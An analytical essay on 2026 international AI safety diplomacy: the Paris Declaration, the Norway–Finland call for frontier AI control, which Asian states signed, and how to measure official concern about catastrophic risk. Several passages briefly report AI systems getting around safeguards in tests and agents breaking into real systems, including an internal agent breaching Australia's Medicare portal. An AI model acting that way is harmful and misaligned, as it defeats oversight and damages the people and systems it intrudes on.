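Countries that help draft a standard can fit it to what their own companies and laboratories already do. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, AI executives and heads of state discussed a forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set global standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, which is not a G7 member, also attended. In such a forum, a government with its own test methods and trained staff could propose wording instead of mostly reacting to others' drafts.

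Hosting a summit can have a similar effect. The November Paris declaration cites the Hiroshima process, which Japan began as G7 chair in 2023, and the company commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. South Korea did not sign the declaration, but the text was based partly on work from its summit.

Skill in testing models might also help a country gain access to them. A lab may need people who can check its model in Thai or Tamil, and a safety institute that has them could ask for early access in return. Access became more valuable in June, when the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Euronews' *G7 summit* (2026) predicted that this power over allies would be a concern at the talks in Evian. The leaders there discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)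 reported.

But as Britain found in June, a government that tests a model learns about it but isn't guaranteed access to it. Access under the new scheme might depend more on alliances than on skill, and of the four Asian countries that have said little about catastrophic risk, only Japan belongs to the G7.

Countries could also make a business of AI assurance, which is testing, auditing and certification by someone other than the developer. Norway builds few of the world's ships, but DNV, founded there in 1864, is one of the largest companies that certify them. If governments require independent evaluation of AI, a country won't need a frontier lab to compete for the work, only testers whom foreign regulators trust. Without such laws, the customers are companies that choose to pay for a test, and they may look for a lenient tester, as some bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies before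 2008.

Finally, a country may want to stay independent of both the United States and China. A standard backed by many countries could, for example, spare Singapore from choosing between American and Chinese rules. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told them that the American president seemed to care only about beating China.

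Several agreements combine AI safety with independence. Norway and Canada agreed to promote safe frontier models while expanding computing capacity and reducing their dependence on others, according to a statement from the Prime Minister of Canada. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will focus mainly on frontier safety when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. The region's ministers also adopted a statement on relying too heavily on a few digital providers. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted a blueprint, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, for pooling infrastructure, data and talent to protect states' sovereignty, competitiveness and security.

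The goals of access and independence conflict, though. Access to American models depends on Washington's goodwill, which a country may lose by helping to build an alternative. European leaders face the same problem. Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year* describes pressure in Europe to depend less on American technology, while the US secretary of state was telling diplomats to play down talk of an American "kill switch" over AI.

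### The September call

Støre texted Carney about a plan to regulate AI and, according to Zeff and colleagues, had his agreement within ten minutes. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the plan on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the coalition had 22 leaders from 20 countries. One was the president of the European Commission.

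The signatories pointed to AI systems that had recently got around safeguards during tests and broken into real systems. They wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

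None of this is binding. The word "mandatory" appears, but no law or regulator enforces it, and the signatories agreed only to explore creating an institution. They also wanted stronger oversight that would not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Countries that are catching up could have signed for that condition alone.

Leaders met on 28 October, between the September call and the Paris Declaration. The declaration's list of earlier efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation includes the September call but not this meeting. Attending a meeting is also weaker evidence of a government's position than signing a text, since a leader can attend to object.

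### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is longer than the September call and covers loss of control in more detail.

The first of its three main commitments is a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results.

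The second concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. The internal-use clause matters because the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model. Governments recognised a need for laws clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not promise to pass any.

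The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. On incidents, the signatories only recognised the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They wanted "timely" information but set no deadline, which leaves room for another delay like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach.

The declaration has no penalties, no deadlines and no body to check compliance. Developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration sets no shared level of risk at which every company would have to hold a model back. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part.

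The wording differs between official copies. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy, the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification. The difference is important because the text has no penalties, and verification means checking whether others keep their promises.

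### Which Asian states signed

The table uses the September list as it stood at the launch and the Dutch government's Paris list of 10 November. Both texts were open to further signatures. No other Asian state, including China, is on either list.

| State | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Signed | Not listed |
| Japan | Not listed | Signed |
| South Korea | Not listed | Not listed |
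| India | Not listed | Not listed |
| Bahrain | Signed | Signed |
| Kazakhstan | Signed | Not listed |
| Türkiye | Signed | Not listed |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed | Not listed |

Japan is listed as a signatory, but Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Takaichi had not signed. The Canadian list of 9 November has six states, not including Japan, with a note that it was still being updated. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Most likely Japan joined within a day and Ziegler relied on the earlier list. The Tokyo company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list.

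Neither text includes reasons from the countries that did not sign, and guessing them would be a mistake. A missing signature is not reliable evidence of low concern. France was not on the September list, although that week Macron was pressing for stronger controls and his government had asked the UN Security Council to take up AI. Of the 20 countries that signed in September, 15 were missing from the Paris list seven weeks later, including Australia, which was planning a new AI regulator at the time.

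South Korea and India had other channels for AI diplomacy. The Council of the EU's *Timeline international summits addressing artificial intelligence* records that the EU and South Korea agreed in June to conclude an arrangement on AI innovation and governance. The EU and India had agreed in January to work together on AI, including research.

### Costly commitments

A prime minister who talks about loss of control over AI to win influence still makes the subject more prominent, and ministries will prepare briefings on it. If concern is measured by salience, this counts as a rise. But it is weak evidence of how worried anyone is, or of what the government will do once the subject stops being useful.

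Commitments that use up money, growth or diplomatic goodwill can help show whether a government is serious about safety. In "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a threat or promise believable. A government can sink costs by spending money it won't get back, as with a safety budget, or tie its hands by making it more damaging to back out later, as with a law that carries penalties.

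| Commitment | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending on tests for dangerous capabilities or on research into control | A large AI budget with no separate sum for these risks |
| Binding duties | A law with penalties that also covers the country's own developers | Principles, guidance or a signed declaration |
| Mandatory testing | A regulator that can hold back a model until it passes | Voluntary tests with a company's consent |
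| Friction | Going ahead after an ally or a national champion objects | A text that the ally's own companies also signed |

A national champion is a company that a government supports as its country's main contender in an industry. Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration meets any of these standards by itself. Japan's new budget for its safety institute partly meets the standard for money, because the planned work includes some tests for dangerous misuse. Australia's proposed fines would meet the standard for binding duties, and probably the one for friction, if they became law and covered Australian developers too.

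Signing the Paris text probably caused Japan little trouble with Washington. An American cabinet member had joined the discussion, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed. The September call was a bit riskier for Singapore, because it raised the possibility of an international institution for AI, and the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. But Singapore signed with 19 other countries, which made it harder for Washington to single any of them out.

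Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, went much further in *Statement* (2026). He called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself. He also wanted countries to close their markets to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Closing the market would be especially revealing in a middle power, because a government that turned away a model its own businesses wanted would give up access, one of the main gains diplomacy was supposed to bring.

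The checklist can overstate or understate a government's concern about catastrophe. A fine on an American company may protect a local competitor, and a testing budget may be industrial policy, so it matters whether the government would have done the same without that concern. Sierra Leone may be very worried but unable to pay for a testing laboratory.

### Positioning and lasting institutions

There is a fairly strong case that all this is positioning. The signatories ask for limits that would mostly affect other countries' companies, and they promise little that anyone could enforce. Some of the same governments are using AI agreements to pursue computing capacity and defence cooperation. The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three days after the Paris meeting, covers both, along with AI security and international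 governance.

But governments have built useful institutions for mixed reasons before. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act largely to win acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. It also contained human rights promises that Soviet leaders didn't expect to matter much. Activists in Moscow and Prague then used those promises against their own governments, and they came up repeatedly at later conferences.

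Human rights treaties also provide the best evidence against optimism. Oona Hathaway's "Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?" (2002) compared countries that had ratified such treaties with countries that had not. Those that had ratified often had human rights records no better than otherwise expected, and sometimes worse. Hathaway suggested that joining a treaty can relieve the pressure on a government to change. A prime minister could likewise answer questions about AI safety by pointing to an agreement the country has signed.

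The Helsinki Final Act had at least one advantage over the Paris Declaration, which sets no date for a review. It came with a follow-up conference planned for Belgrade in 1977, where other governments could ask what had happened. The Paris Declaration does mention an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose founding members in 2024 included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. If the network's staff start publishing comparable test results every year, the work could continue even after the leaders' reasons for signing no longer apply. The charge that the signatories were positioning themselves will look right if the public repository is still empty a year from now.

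### Timing and the need to name the gain first

If countries take up frontier safety to gain influence, their interest should rise when they have a chance to gain it. That chance could come when a country hopes to host a summit, when the United States leaves a gap in international leadership, or when access to models becomes scarce. Interest should fall once the summit is over or another country takes the lead.

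Japan fits part of this pattern. In April, Macron welcomed Takaichi's wish to host an AI summit, and the two governments agreed to deepen cooperation on the safety and security risks of AI models (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). At the November meeting, she named loss of control as a security challenge and repeated that Japan wanted to host a summit soon (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). Her wish to host came before the summer's incidents, but her remark on loss of control came after them, so the incidents could explain that remark as well as middle-power diplomacy could.

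Middle-power theory fits the September 2026 call less well. It can help explain why Norway led and why it chose a coalition, but not why it acted that month. Norway and Finland were already middle powers in 2023, with much the same diplomats and the same lack of frontier labs. But by September 2026, AI agents had broken into real systems, and the head of Anthropic had urged a slower pace nine days before the call.

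A bigger weakness, which the theory shares with the idea of exposure, is that it can explain almost any diplomatic move. It can explain Singapore signing a text as building influence, and Singapore refusing to sign as keeping room to maneuver between the great powers. Similarly, a country that hosts a summit can be described as acting as a convener, and a country that skips one as saving its effort for a better forum. Because the theory offers four possible gains, two of which conflict, someone can always find one that fits after the fact.

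Testing the diplomatic explanation requires naming the expected gain beforehand. If Japan stands to gain the influence that comes with hosting a summit, its spending and staff for work on loss of control should grow until the summit, then level off or shrink within about a year. If officials are worried about the danger, we would expect the work to continue even when foreign leaders aren't paying attention. We would also expect Japan to set up the whistleblower channel it promised in Paris, even though that would win it very little prestige.

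The "trusted partners" scheme offers a similar test of the theory as it applies to access. If countries can earn a place through their skill at testing, the theory predicts that South Korea, Singapore and India will all expand their testing teams soon after the rules become clear. If places go only to close allies, it predicts that the three will invest in their own models.

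## Is concern low, or only its wording in official documents?

In November 2023 Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India all signed the Bletchley Park declaration, which warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A search of official texts from that year would therefore find the word "catastrophic" for all four countries. This seems to conflict with the assumption behind every explanation so far, that Asian governments had little concern about catastrophic risk. But the declaration was a joint text for a British summit, so the signatures may show only that none of the four objected to the word.

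Word counts can also miss real concern. An official who fears that an AI system could shut down a power grid may write about cyber security, critical infrastructure or public safety without using the word "existential". Translation makes this worse. Korean has one word for national security (*anbo*) and another for information security (*boan*), but a translator may use "security" for both, so readers of the English text may not know which is meant. Japanese writers have translated "existential risk" in several ways, including one that uses the word for existentialist philosophy, so a search for one translation misses the others.

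How concerned news coverage seems about mass harm can depend heavily on which words a reader looks for. *AI Safety Forecast Report* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from South Korea's AI safety institute, ranked 232 keywords from 125 major news articles published between August and October 2025 by their links to one another. On a measure that favours words linked to other well-connected words, "terror" came 10th, "security" 11th and "weapon" 17th. "Existential", "extinction" and "catastrophic" did not make the top 20 on any of the three measures. A reader who looked for "extinction" could conclude that journalists had lost interest in mass harm, but could conclude the opposite by looking for "weapon". Neither word would show whether an article was about a pathogen or an armed drone.

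### Three questions to ask of a document

A better method is to read each text, preferably in its original language, and note which hazards it names, how severe a harm it describes, and what duties or money it assigns to preventing that harm.

| Score | Hazards | Severity | Duties or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only everyday harms, such as bias or privacy breaches | No scale given, or harm to individuals | None for these hazards |
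| 1 | A broad category, such as "misuse" or "security" | Serious harm to an essential service or to public order | Voluntary guidance, a request for money or a general budget |
| 2 | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction or attacks on essential systems | Mass casualties, or damage to a whole city or society | A binding duty, or a budget set aside for these hazards |

A text counts as expressing concern about catastrophic risk only if it scores 2 on both hazards and severity, because losing control of an AI system is not always catastrophic. The score for duties or money shows how far the government has committed itself. Adding the three scores together would hide the difference between stating a concern and acting on it. California's SB 53 scores 2 on all three because it names loss of control, covers mass casualties and imposes duties on developers.

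Two people should score each text separately, and they should agree more often than they would by chance. If each marks 90 percent of texts as "not catastrophic", they would agree on 82 percent by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two people agree on 85 percent of texts, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is poor. The scores below are provisional because they come from a single reader.

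### Three statements from South Korea's safety institute

When South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024, Asia Business Daily's report listed AI risks including loss of control in the form of autonomous replication, AI weapon systems and superintelligence. It also listed hallucinations, bias, hacking and deepfakes. The newspaper didn't attribute the list to anyone, so it may not have come from the institute.

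The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, sounded much less alarmed. He told reporters that it would be a collaborative body, "not a regulatory agency", and would help Korean AI companies expand abroad. Deepfakes were the only hazard for which he mentioned a budget. The institute had eight people on loan from its parent organisation and planned to have about 30, while Britain's had about 130. Even if we credit the institute with the newspaper's list, the opening scores 2 for hazards but 0 for both severity and commitments.

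*Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Kim, speaking eleven months later, described a turn from hypothetical threats to malicious use at the leading institutes around the world. He was not announcing a change at his own institute, which expected much more money in 2026 to expand its testing and work with companies such as Scale AI. A word count would suggest falling concern just as the budget was about to rise. But the money was for testing in general, so it isn't evidence of concern about catastrophe either.

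By November 2026 Kim was mostly talking about AI agents. He told ZDNet Korea that the risks seen so far were only the beginning, and that an agent could harm people who had never used AI. He wanted a person to approve any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money, and a separate AI to monitor the agents. He also wanted tests of hacking ability to cover a whole attack, from finding a flaw to reaching the target.

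The institute had asked the government for a testing facility cut off from outside networks, so that a problem during a test couldn't spread to other systems. Such a facility is useful for testing models that might break into real systems, as several had done that year, but it isn't needed to check a chatbot for bias.

Yet Kim's examples were mild. Besides lost files and unwanted payments, he discussed students using AI glasses to cheat on the national university entrance exam, held on the day of the interview. He mentioned AI that helps people make dangerous chemicals alongside AI that gets teenagers addicted, to show that testers need different kinds of expertise. He said the institute cannot approve or stop a release, and still has to get access to companies' models before they launch.

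The institute's work moved closer to catastrophic risk between 2024 and 2026, because it now wanted to study AI agents in isolation and test complete cyberattacks. Its vocabulary suggests that concern fell over the same period, since its examples went from superintelligence to exam cheating. But the choice of examples is weak evidence of what Kim privately worries about, because Korean newspaper readers would naturally be interested in the exam on exam day.

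### Guidance from Japan, Singapore and India

The other three governments have all published guidance on AI for companies, which makes it a convenient type of document to compare.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, direct developers of advanced systems to the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; models that copy themselves or train other models; and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The code is voluntary, but its language is stronger than most people would expect from a country known for its silence on catastrophic risk.

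Seven governments negotiated the code, however, so Japanese officials might not have chosen those words alone. Japan's 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers, which include a principle of "controllability", are a better guide to what its own experts thought. They recommend testing systems in a closed environment before release and being able to shut them down or disconnect them from networks, which are plainly precautions against loss of control. But the harm they describe is to the life, body or property of users and other people, so "controllability" was not a euphemism for preventing mass harm.

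Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, from May 2024, recommends looking for abilities such as autonomous replication and long-term planning so that developers can catch them early, but it doesn't indicate how much damage they could do. India's guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks and mention possible disruption to public order and safety. They also call for a risk assessment framework based on evidence of real harm, which gives less weight to disasters that haven't happened yet.

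| Text | Hazards | Severity | Duties or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, draft development guidelines, 2017 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Japan, business guidelines with the Hiroshima code, 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Singapore, generative AI framework, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea, institute's opening, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea, director's remark, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| India, governance guidelines, 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
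| South Korea, director's interview, 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the seven texts name loss of control or a comparable hazard, so officials had heard of the problem. Only the one that relies on a G7 code describes harm on a catastrophic scale. None attaches a binding duty or a dedicated budget, partly because they are guidance, which is rarely binding in any country. Japan plans to test whether AI systems help with chemical or biological weapons, and its score for commitments would rise if the government set money aside for those tests.

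Seven texts are also far too few to rank the countries. A proper study would cover every AI strategy, law, budget and ministerial speech from each country in each year.

### The Philippine resolution

The term "catastrophic risks of AI" first entered the Philippine congressional record in House Resolution 971, according to Ajay, the engineer in Tokyo who works on evaluations for the Japanese government. Ajay says the term came from Yanro Ferrer, a legislative researcher in the House of Representatives who had been through a local training programme in AI governance. The resolution sought safety standards and mechanisms for risk assessment and oversight.

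The claim that this was a first relies on Ajay, who admires the groups involved. Even if true, it applies only to Congress, because the Philippine government had signed the Bletchley Park declaration in 2023. A House resolution also doesn't become law, so it cannot by itself create duties for companies or authorize spending.

The Philippine House of Representatives' *HB 00057* contains no such phrase, but it proposes an AI safety research fund, financed annually from the national budget, and provides for moratoriums on emerging threats. If Congress passed it and some of the money went to catastrophic risk, the fund would be a bigger commitment than the wording of any resolution.

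One trained staff member may have been enough to introduce the phrase, which fits the explanation based on missing networks. It is also a reason not to read too much into a single phrase, because a different researcher drafting the same resolution might have asked for the same standards in the name of public safety.

### What AI researchers believe

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. The best-known regional comparison is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, a response rate of 15 percent. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. They gave a median 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction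 or similarly permanent disempowerment, compared with 5 percent for both the North American and European groups.

That is the opposite of what we would expect if the Asian group were simply complacent, but a small change in the answers could erase the difference. Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 percent to 10 when the share of a group answering 5 percent or less falls from 51 percent to 49. On the survey's question about "extremely bad" outcomes from human-level AI, with extinction as an example, the median was 5 percent in every region. The Asian group also gave a higher chance of extremely good outcomes than the North American group, 15 percent compared with 10.

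The survey also grouped people by where they had studied, so a graduate of a university in Delhi or Seoul who now works in California counted as Asian. It treated Asia as one region, which hides any difference between Japan and India. Katja Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods adds that people who had studied in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as researchers overall. The lower response rate affects the worldwide average, but it would distort the Asian median only if worried and unworried researchers from Asia responded at different rates.

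O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran a larger survey in June and July 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They emailed 99,516 researchers and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of the number emailed. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment and control. This doesn't contradict Grace and colleagues' findings, because someone may put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about losing a job. The survey team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people worried about control or alignment. The most common answer,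 "malicious use", at about 11 percent, could include anything from online fraud to an engineered pandemic.

The survey was only in English, so its sample was probably least representative in Asia. About 8 percent of respondents who gave a country worked in China, and roughly 130 respondents were in India, judging by the published figures. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, employer and several attitudes, but not by region.

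Interview findings differ from those of the 2023 survey. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people with experience of China's AI community described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One Chinese professor said that the country's companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. But interviewees from Germany and Britain described similar scepticism, and one contrasted it with the mindset in Silicon Valley. If people in China, Germany and Britain share this scepticism, distance from the leading American labs explains it better than Asian culture does, although a few interviews can't establish either explanation.

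Concern may depend more on familiarity with AI safety than on region. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of about 110 experts with a response rate of 10 percent, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. The arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read them.

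Researchers' support for slowing AI has probably grown since these surveys. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers said slower AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks, and a worldwide figure can't show whether opinion also changed among researchers in Asia.

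### Two ways to misread an official document

Suppose 10 out of 100 official documents address catastrophic risk. A search for "existential" might find only two of them. A search for "security" might find all ten, along with 50 about passwords, fraud and border control, so five out of every six results would be irrelevant.

Advocates raising money may treat silence as indifference, and governments defending their record may count every security project as work on catastrophe. Silence is evidence of low concern only when the subject clearly belongs in the document. Leaving out loss of control is much stronger evidence in a 2026 plan for testing frontier models than in a 2019 ethics charter. Likewise, a mention of security should count as concern about catastrophe only if the text describes mass harm or deals with something that could cause it, such as a pathogen or an attack on a national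 power grid.

By that standard, official concern about catastrophic risk really was low, though not absent. Governments named the hazards but rarely described mass harm and committed little to preventing it. The catch-up explanation predicts this combination, because a government can mention loss of control without holding back its national industry, while limits on that industry would hold it back considerably. A cultural explanation based on affection for robots fits less well, since Japanese experts were recommending shutdown measures in 2017.

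Officials may still be naming a hazard without giving its scale because they are reluctant to alarm their superiors. Researchers could test this by comparing what the same ministry writes for foreign and domestic readers. If Japanese officials regularly describe mass harm in papers for the G7 but leave it out of briefings for their own ministers, the briefings understate their concern.

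## Can cultural explanations be tested?

Comparing what Japanese ministries write for foreign and domestic readers could provide evidence against the theory that officials keep quiet out of deference. Most cultural accounts of national attitudes to AI can't be tested, because they assume a fixed national character or rely on a trait chosen after seeing what the country did.

### National character and hindsight

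Essentialism means treating a nation's culture as a fixed, uniform nature that determines what its people think. For example, Thomas Ramge wrote in his 2018 book on AI that robots are "enemies in Europe, servants in America, colleagues in China ...". Emily Cross quotes the line in Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* but adds that research might not fully support such strict divisions.

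Short cultural explanations are tempting because they are memorable and most readers can't check them. They also don't require knowledge of a country's institutions. A European writer can cite Shinto as an explanation without knowing how Japan's Cabinet Office works.

Japan also has a genre of books, *nihonjinron*, about what makes the Japanese unique. In *The Myth of Japanese Uniqueness* (1986), Peter Dale argued that much of it was nationalism presented as scholarship. Ross Mouer and Yoshio Sugimoto objected in *Images of Japanese Society* (1986) that its writers picked convenient anecdotes and ignored differences of class, sex and region.

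Claims of uniqueness can also serve an interest. In the 1980s, Japanese ski makers argued that Japan's snow was different in order to defend a safety standard that favoured their products. Sabanovic (2014) cites critical studies of robotics suggesting that robots are seen as native to Japanese culture because the government and others keep promoting that image. If so, the affection for robots that is supposed to explain Japanese policy is partly a result of industrial policy.

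Even people who repeat the cultural explanation may not believe it describes them. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) recall interviews in which Japanese researchers commonly gave Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, though none admitted to believing in animism personally.

Reasoning after the fact is a separate mistake. Someone who already knows that Japan said little about catastrophic risk looks for a Japanese trait that would produce silence, and any country has so many traits that one will seem to fit. Suppose four of eight countries took up the subject, and a writer checks 50 unrelated traits, each found in four of the eight at random. Each trait has a 1 in 70 chance of matching exactly the four countries that took up the subject, so the chance that at least one of the 50 matches is 51 percent.

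Gelman (2013) argues that searching for the causes of a known outcome is useful for checking models and generating hypotheses. Japan's silence on catastrophic risk can suggest that deference matters, but testing that idea requires another case.

### What political culture can explain

David Elkins and Richard Simeon set out the most useful rules for testing cultural explanations in "A Cause in Search of Its Effect, or What Does Political Culture Explain?" (1979). They defined political culture as a group's shared assumptions about politics, which determine the options its members notice. Culture might therefore explain why a government considered options A and B but never thought of C. It is unlikely to explain why the government chose A over B.

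Japanese officials moved towards regulating the most powerful models in 2024, so they had clearly noticed that option. On this view, culture does not explain well why they dropped it a year later. It might better explain why no Japanese ministry has ever proposed certain other options.

Elkins and Simeon also wanted researchers to rule out structural and institutional causes before turning to culture. Otherwise "culture" becomes a name for whatever is left unexplained. *Political Culture* (1992) complained that scholars had used the concept so loosely "as to render it meaningless".

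National culture scores can help test a cultural explanation only if someone first states what behavior a high or low score should produce. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede derived the best-known scores from surveys of IBM employees around 1970, so they were not fitted to AI policy. His index of uncertainty avoidance, roughly how threatened people feel by ambiguous situations, puts Japan at 92, South Korea at 85, India at 40 and Singapore at 8. But a dislike of uncertainty could lead a society to regulate a poorly understood technology early, or to refuse to discuss speculative dangers at all.

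Hofstede's national scores are shaky. In 2002, Brendan McSweeney objected that Hofstede had treated the staff of one company as typical of whole nations, often based on very few people, such as 58 in Singapore. McSweeney's *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) adds that, by Hofstede's own figure, nationality accounts for only 4.2 percent of the variation between individuals' answers. At that level, knowing someone's nationality reduces the typical error in guessing their answer by about 2 percent.

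Hofstede replied that the scores describe nations, not individuals, and that they correlate with many other national statistics. That is a fair defence when the outcome depends on millions of people, such as how much a country saves, but AI policy depends on a few dozen officials, who are hardly a random sample. *Claiming too much, delivering too little* (McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou, 2016) also tested one of Hofstede's favourite generalisations against data on industrial conflict and found that it had no predictive power.

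The shortcomings of Hofstede's scores don't justify dismissing all cultural measurement. The groups that Ge and colleagues surveyed differed far more than Hofstede's nations did, at least on whether people wanted an AI with influence of its own. Researchers can learn much more from asking a narrow question about AI, of people who differ on it, than from a general score for a nation.

### Three tests

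A culture that hardly changes cannot by itself explain a rapid change. Stanford HAI reports Ipsos polling in which the share of Indians who say AI products make them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed. Hindu tradition did not change in that year. A constant cultural trait could still affect how strongly people respond to a new event, but it would then explain only the size of the response, while the event would explain the timing.

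A cultural explanation must also account for differences within Asia, which a shared "Asian" culture cannot do. The same problem arose in an earlier debate about democracy. In 1994 Singapore's former prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, told *Foreign Affairs* that East Asian societies rested on different values from Western ones. Kim Dae-jung, later South Korea's president, replied in the same journal that Asia had democratic traditions of its own. By then South Korea had been holding free presidential elections for several years, while one party still dominated Singapore, so their common Confucian heritage could not explain the difference.

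Cultural explanations that rely on a narrower trait, such as Shinto or sontaku, cover fewer countries. Shinto cannot explain why India or Singapore said little about catastrophic risk in 2023, and a separate trait for each of the four countries that said little seems less convincing than one condition that all four shared.

Finally, a cultural trait does not explain an outcome if it could equally well explain the opposite one. Max Weber argued that Confucianism had held back capitalism in China. By the 1980s, after Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had grown rich, other writers were just as plausibly crediting Confucian discipline and respect for education with their success. Japanese caution has the same weakness as an explanation, since people have used it to explain both why Japan avoids speculative dangers and why it should take them seriously. Anyone who relies on it has to say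 beforehand what caution would lead Japan to do and what behavior would prove them wrong.

### Scoring a prediction

Probability theory offers a simple way to compare the two explanations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before a country acts, the cultural explanation implies a 20 percent chance that the country will set up a body to test for loss of control within two years, and the structural explanation implies a 60 percent chance. If the country does set one up, the evidence favours the structural explanation by three to one.

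Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing this evidence should now give the structural one a probability of 75 percent. Someone who thought the cultural explanation four times as likely should still favour it, but only by four to three. If the country had done nothing, the evidence would have favoured the cultural explanation by 80 to 40, or two to one.

Suppose a culturalist sees the new testing body and adds to the cultural explanation that the country has always respected technical expertise. The move now has a 60 percent chance under this explanation too, which nominally removes the three-to-one advantage. But the revised explanation did not predict the move, because the culturalist raised the probability only after seeing the result.

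It is fairer to count both versions of the cultural explanation from the start, because an explanation that can fit more outcomes should get less credit for fitting the one observed. If a culturalist would have been equally ready to argue from indifference, which gives the evidence a probability of 20 percent, or from respect for expertise, which gives it 60 percent, then the cultural explanation as a whole gives it the average, 40 percent. The structural explanation gives it 60 percent, so the evidence favours structure by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to one.

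If one country's decision to act favours the structural explanation by 3 to 1, three countries that all acted would favour it by 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3) only if they decided independently. If one dangerous model alarmed them all in the same week, or two of them copied the third, the combined ratio could be close to 3 to 1.

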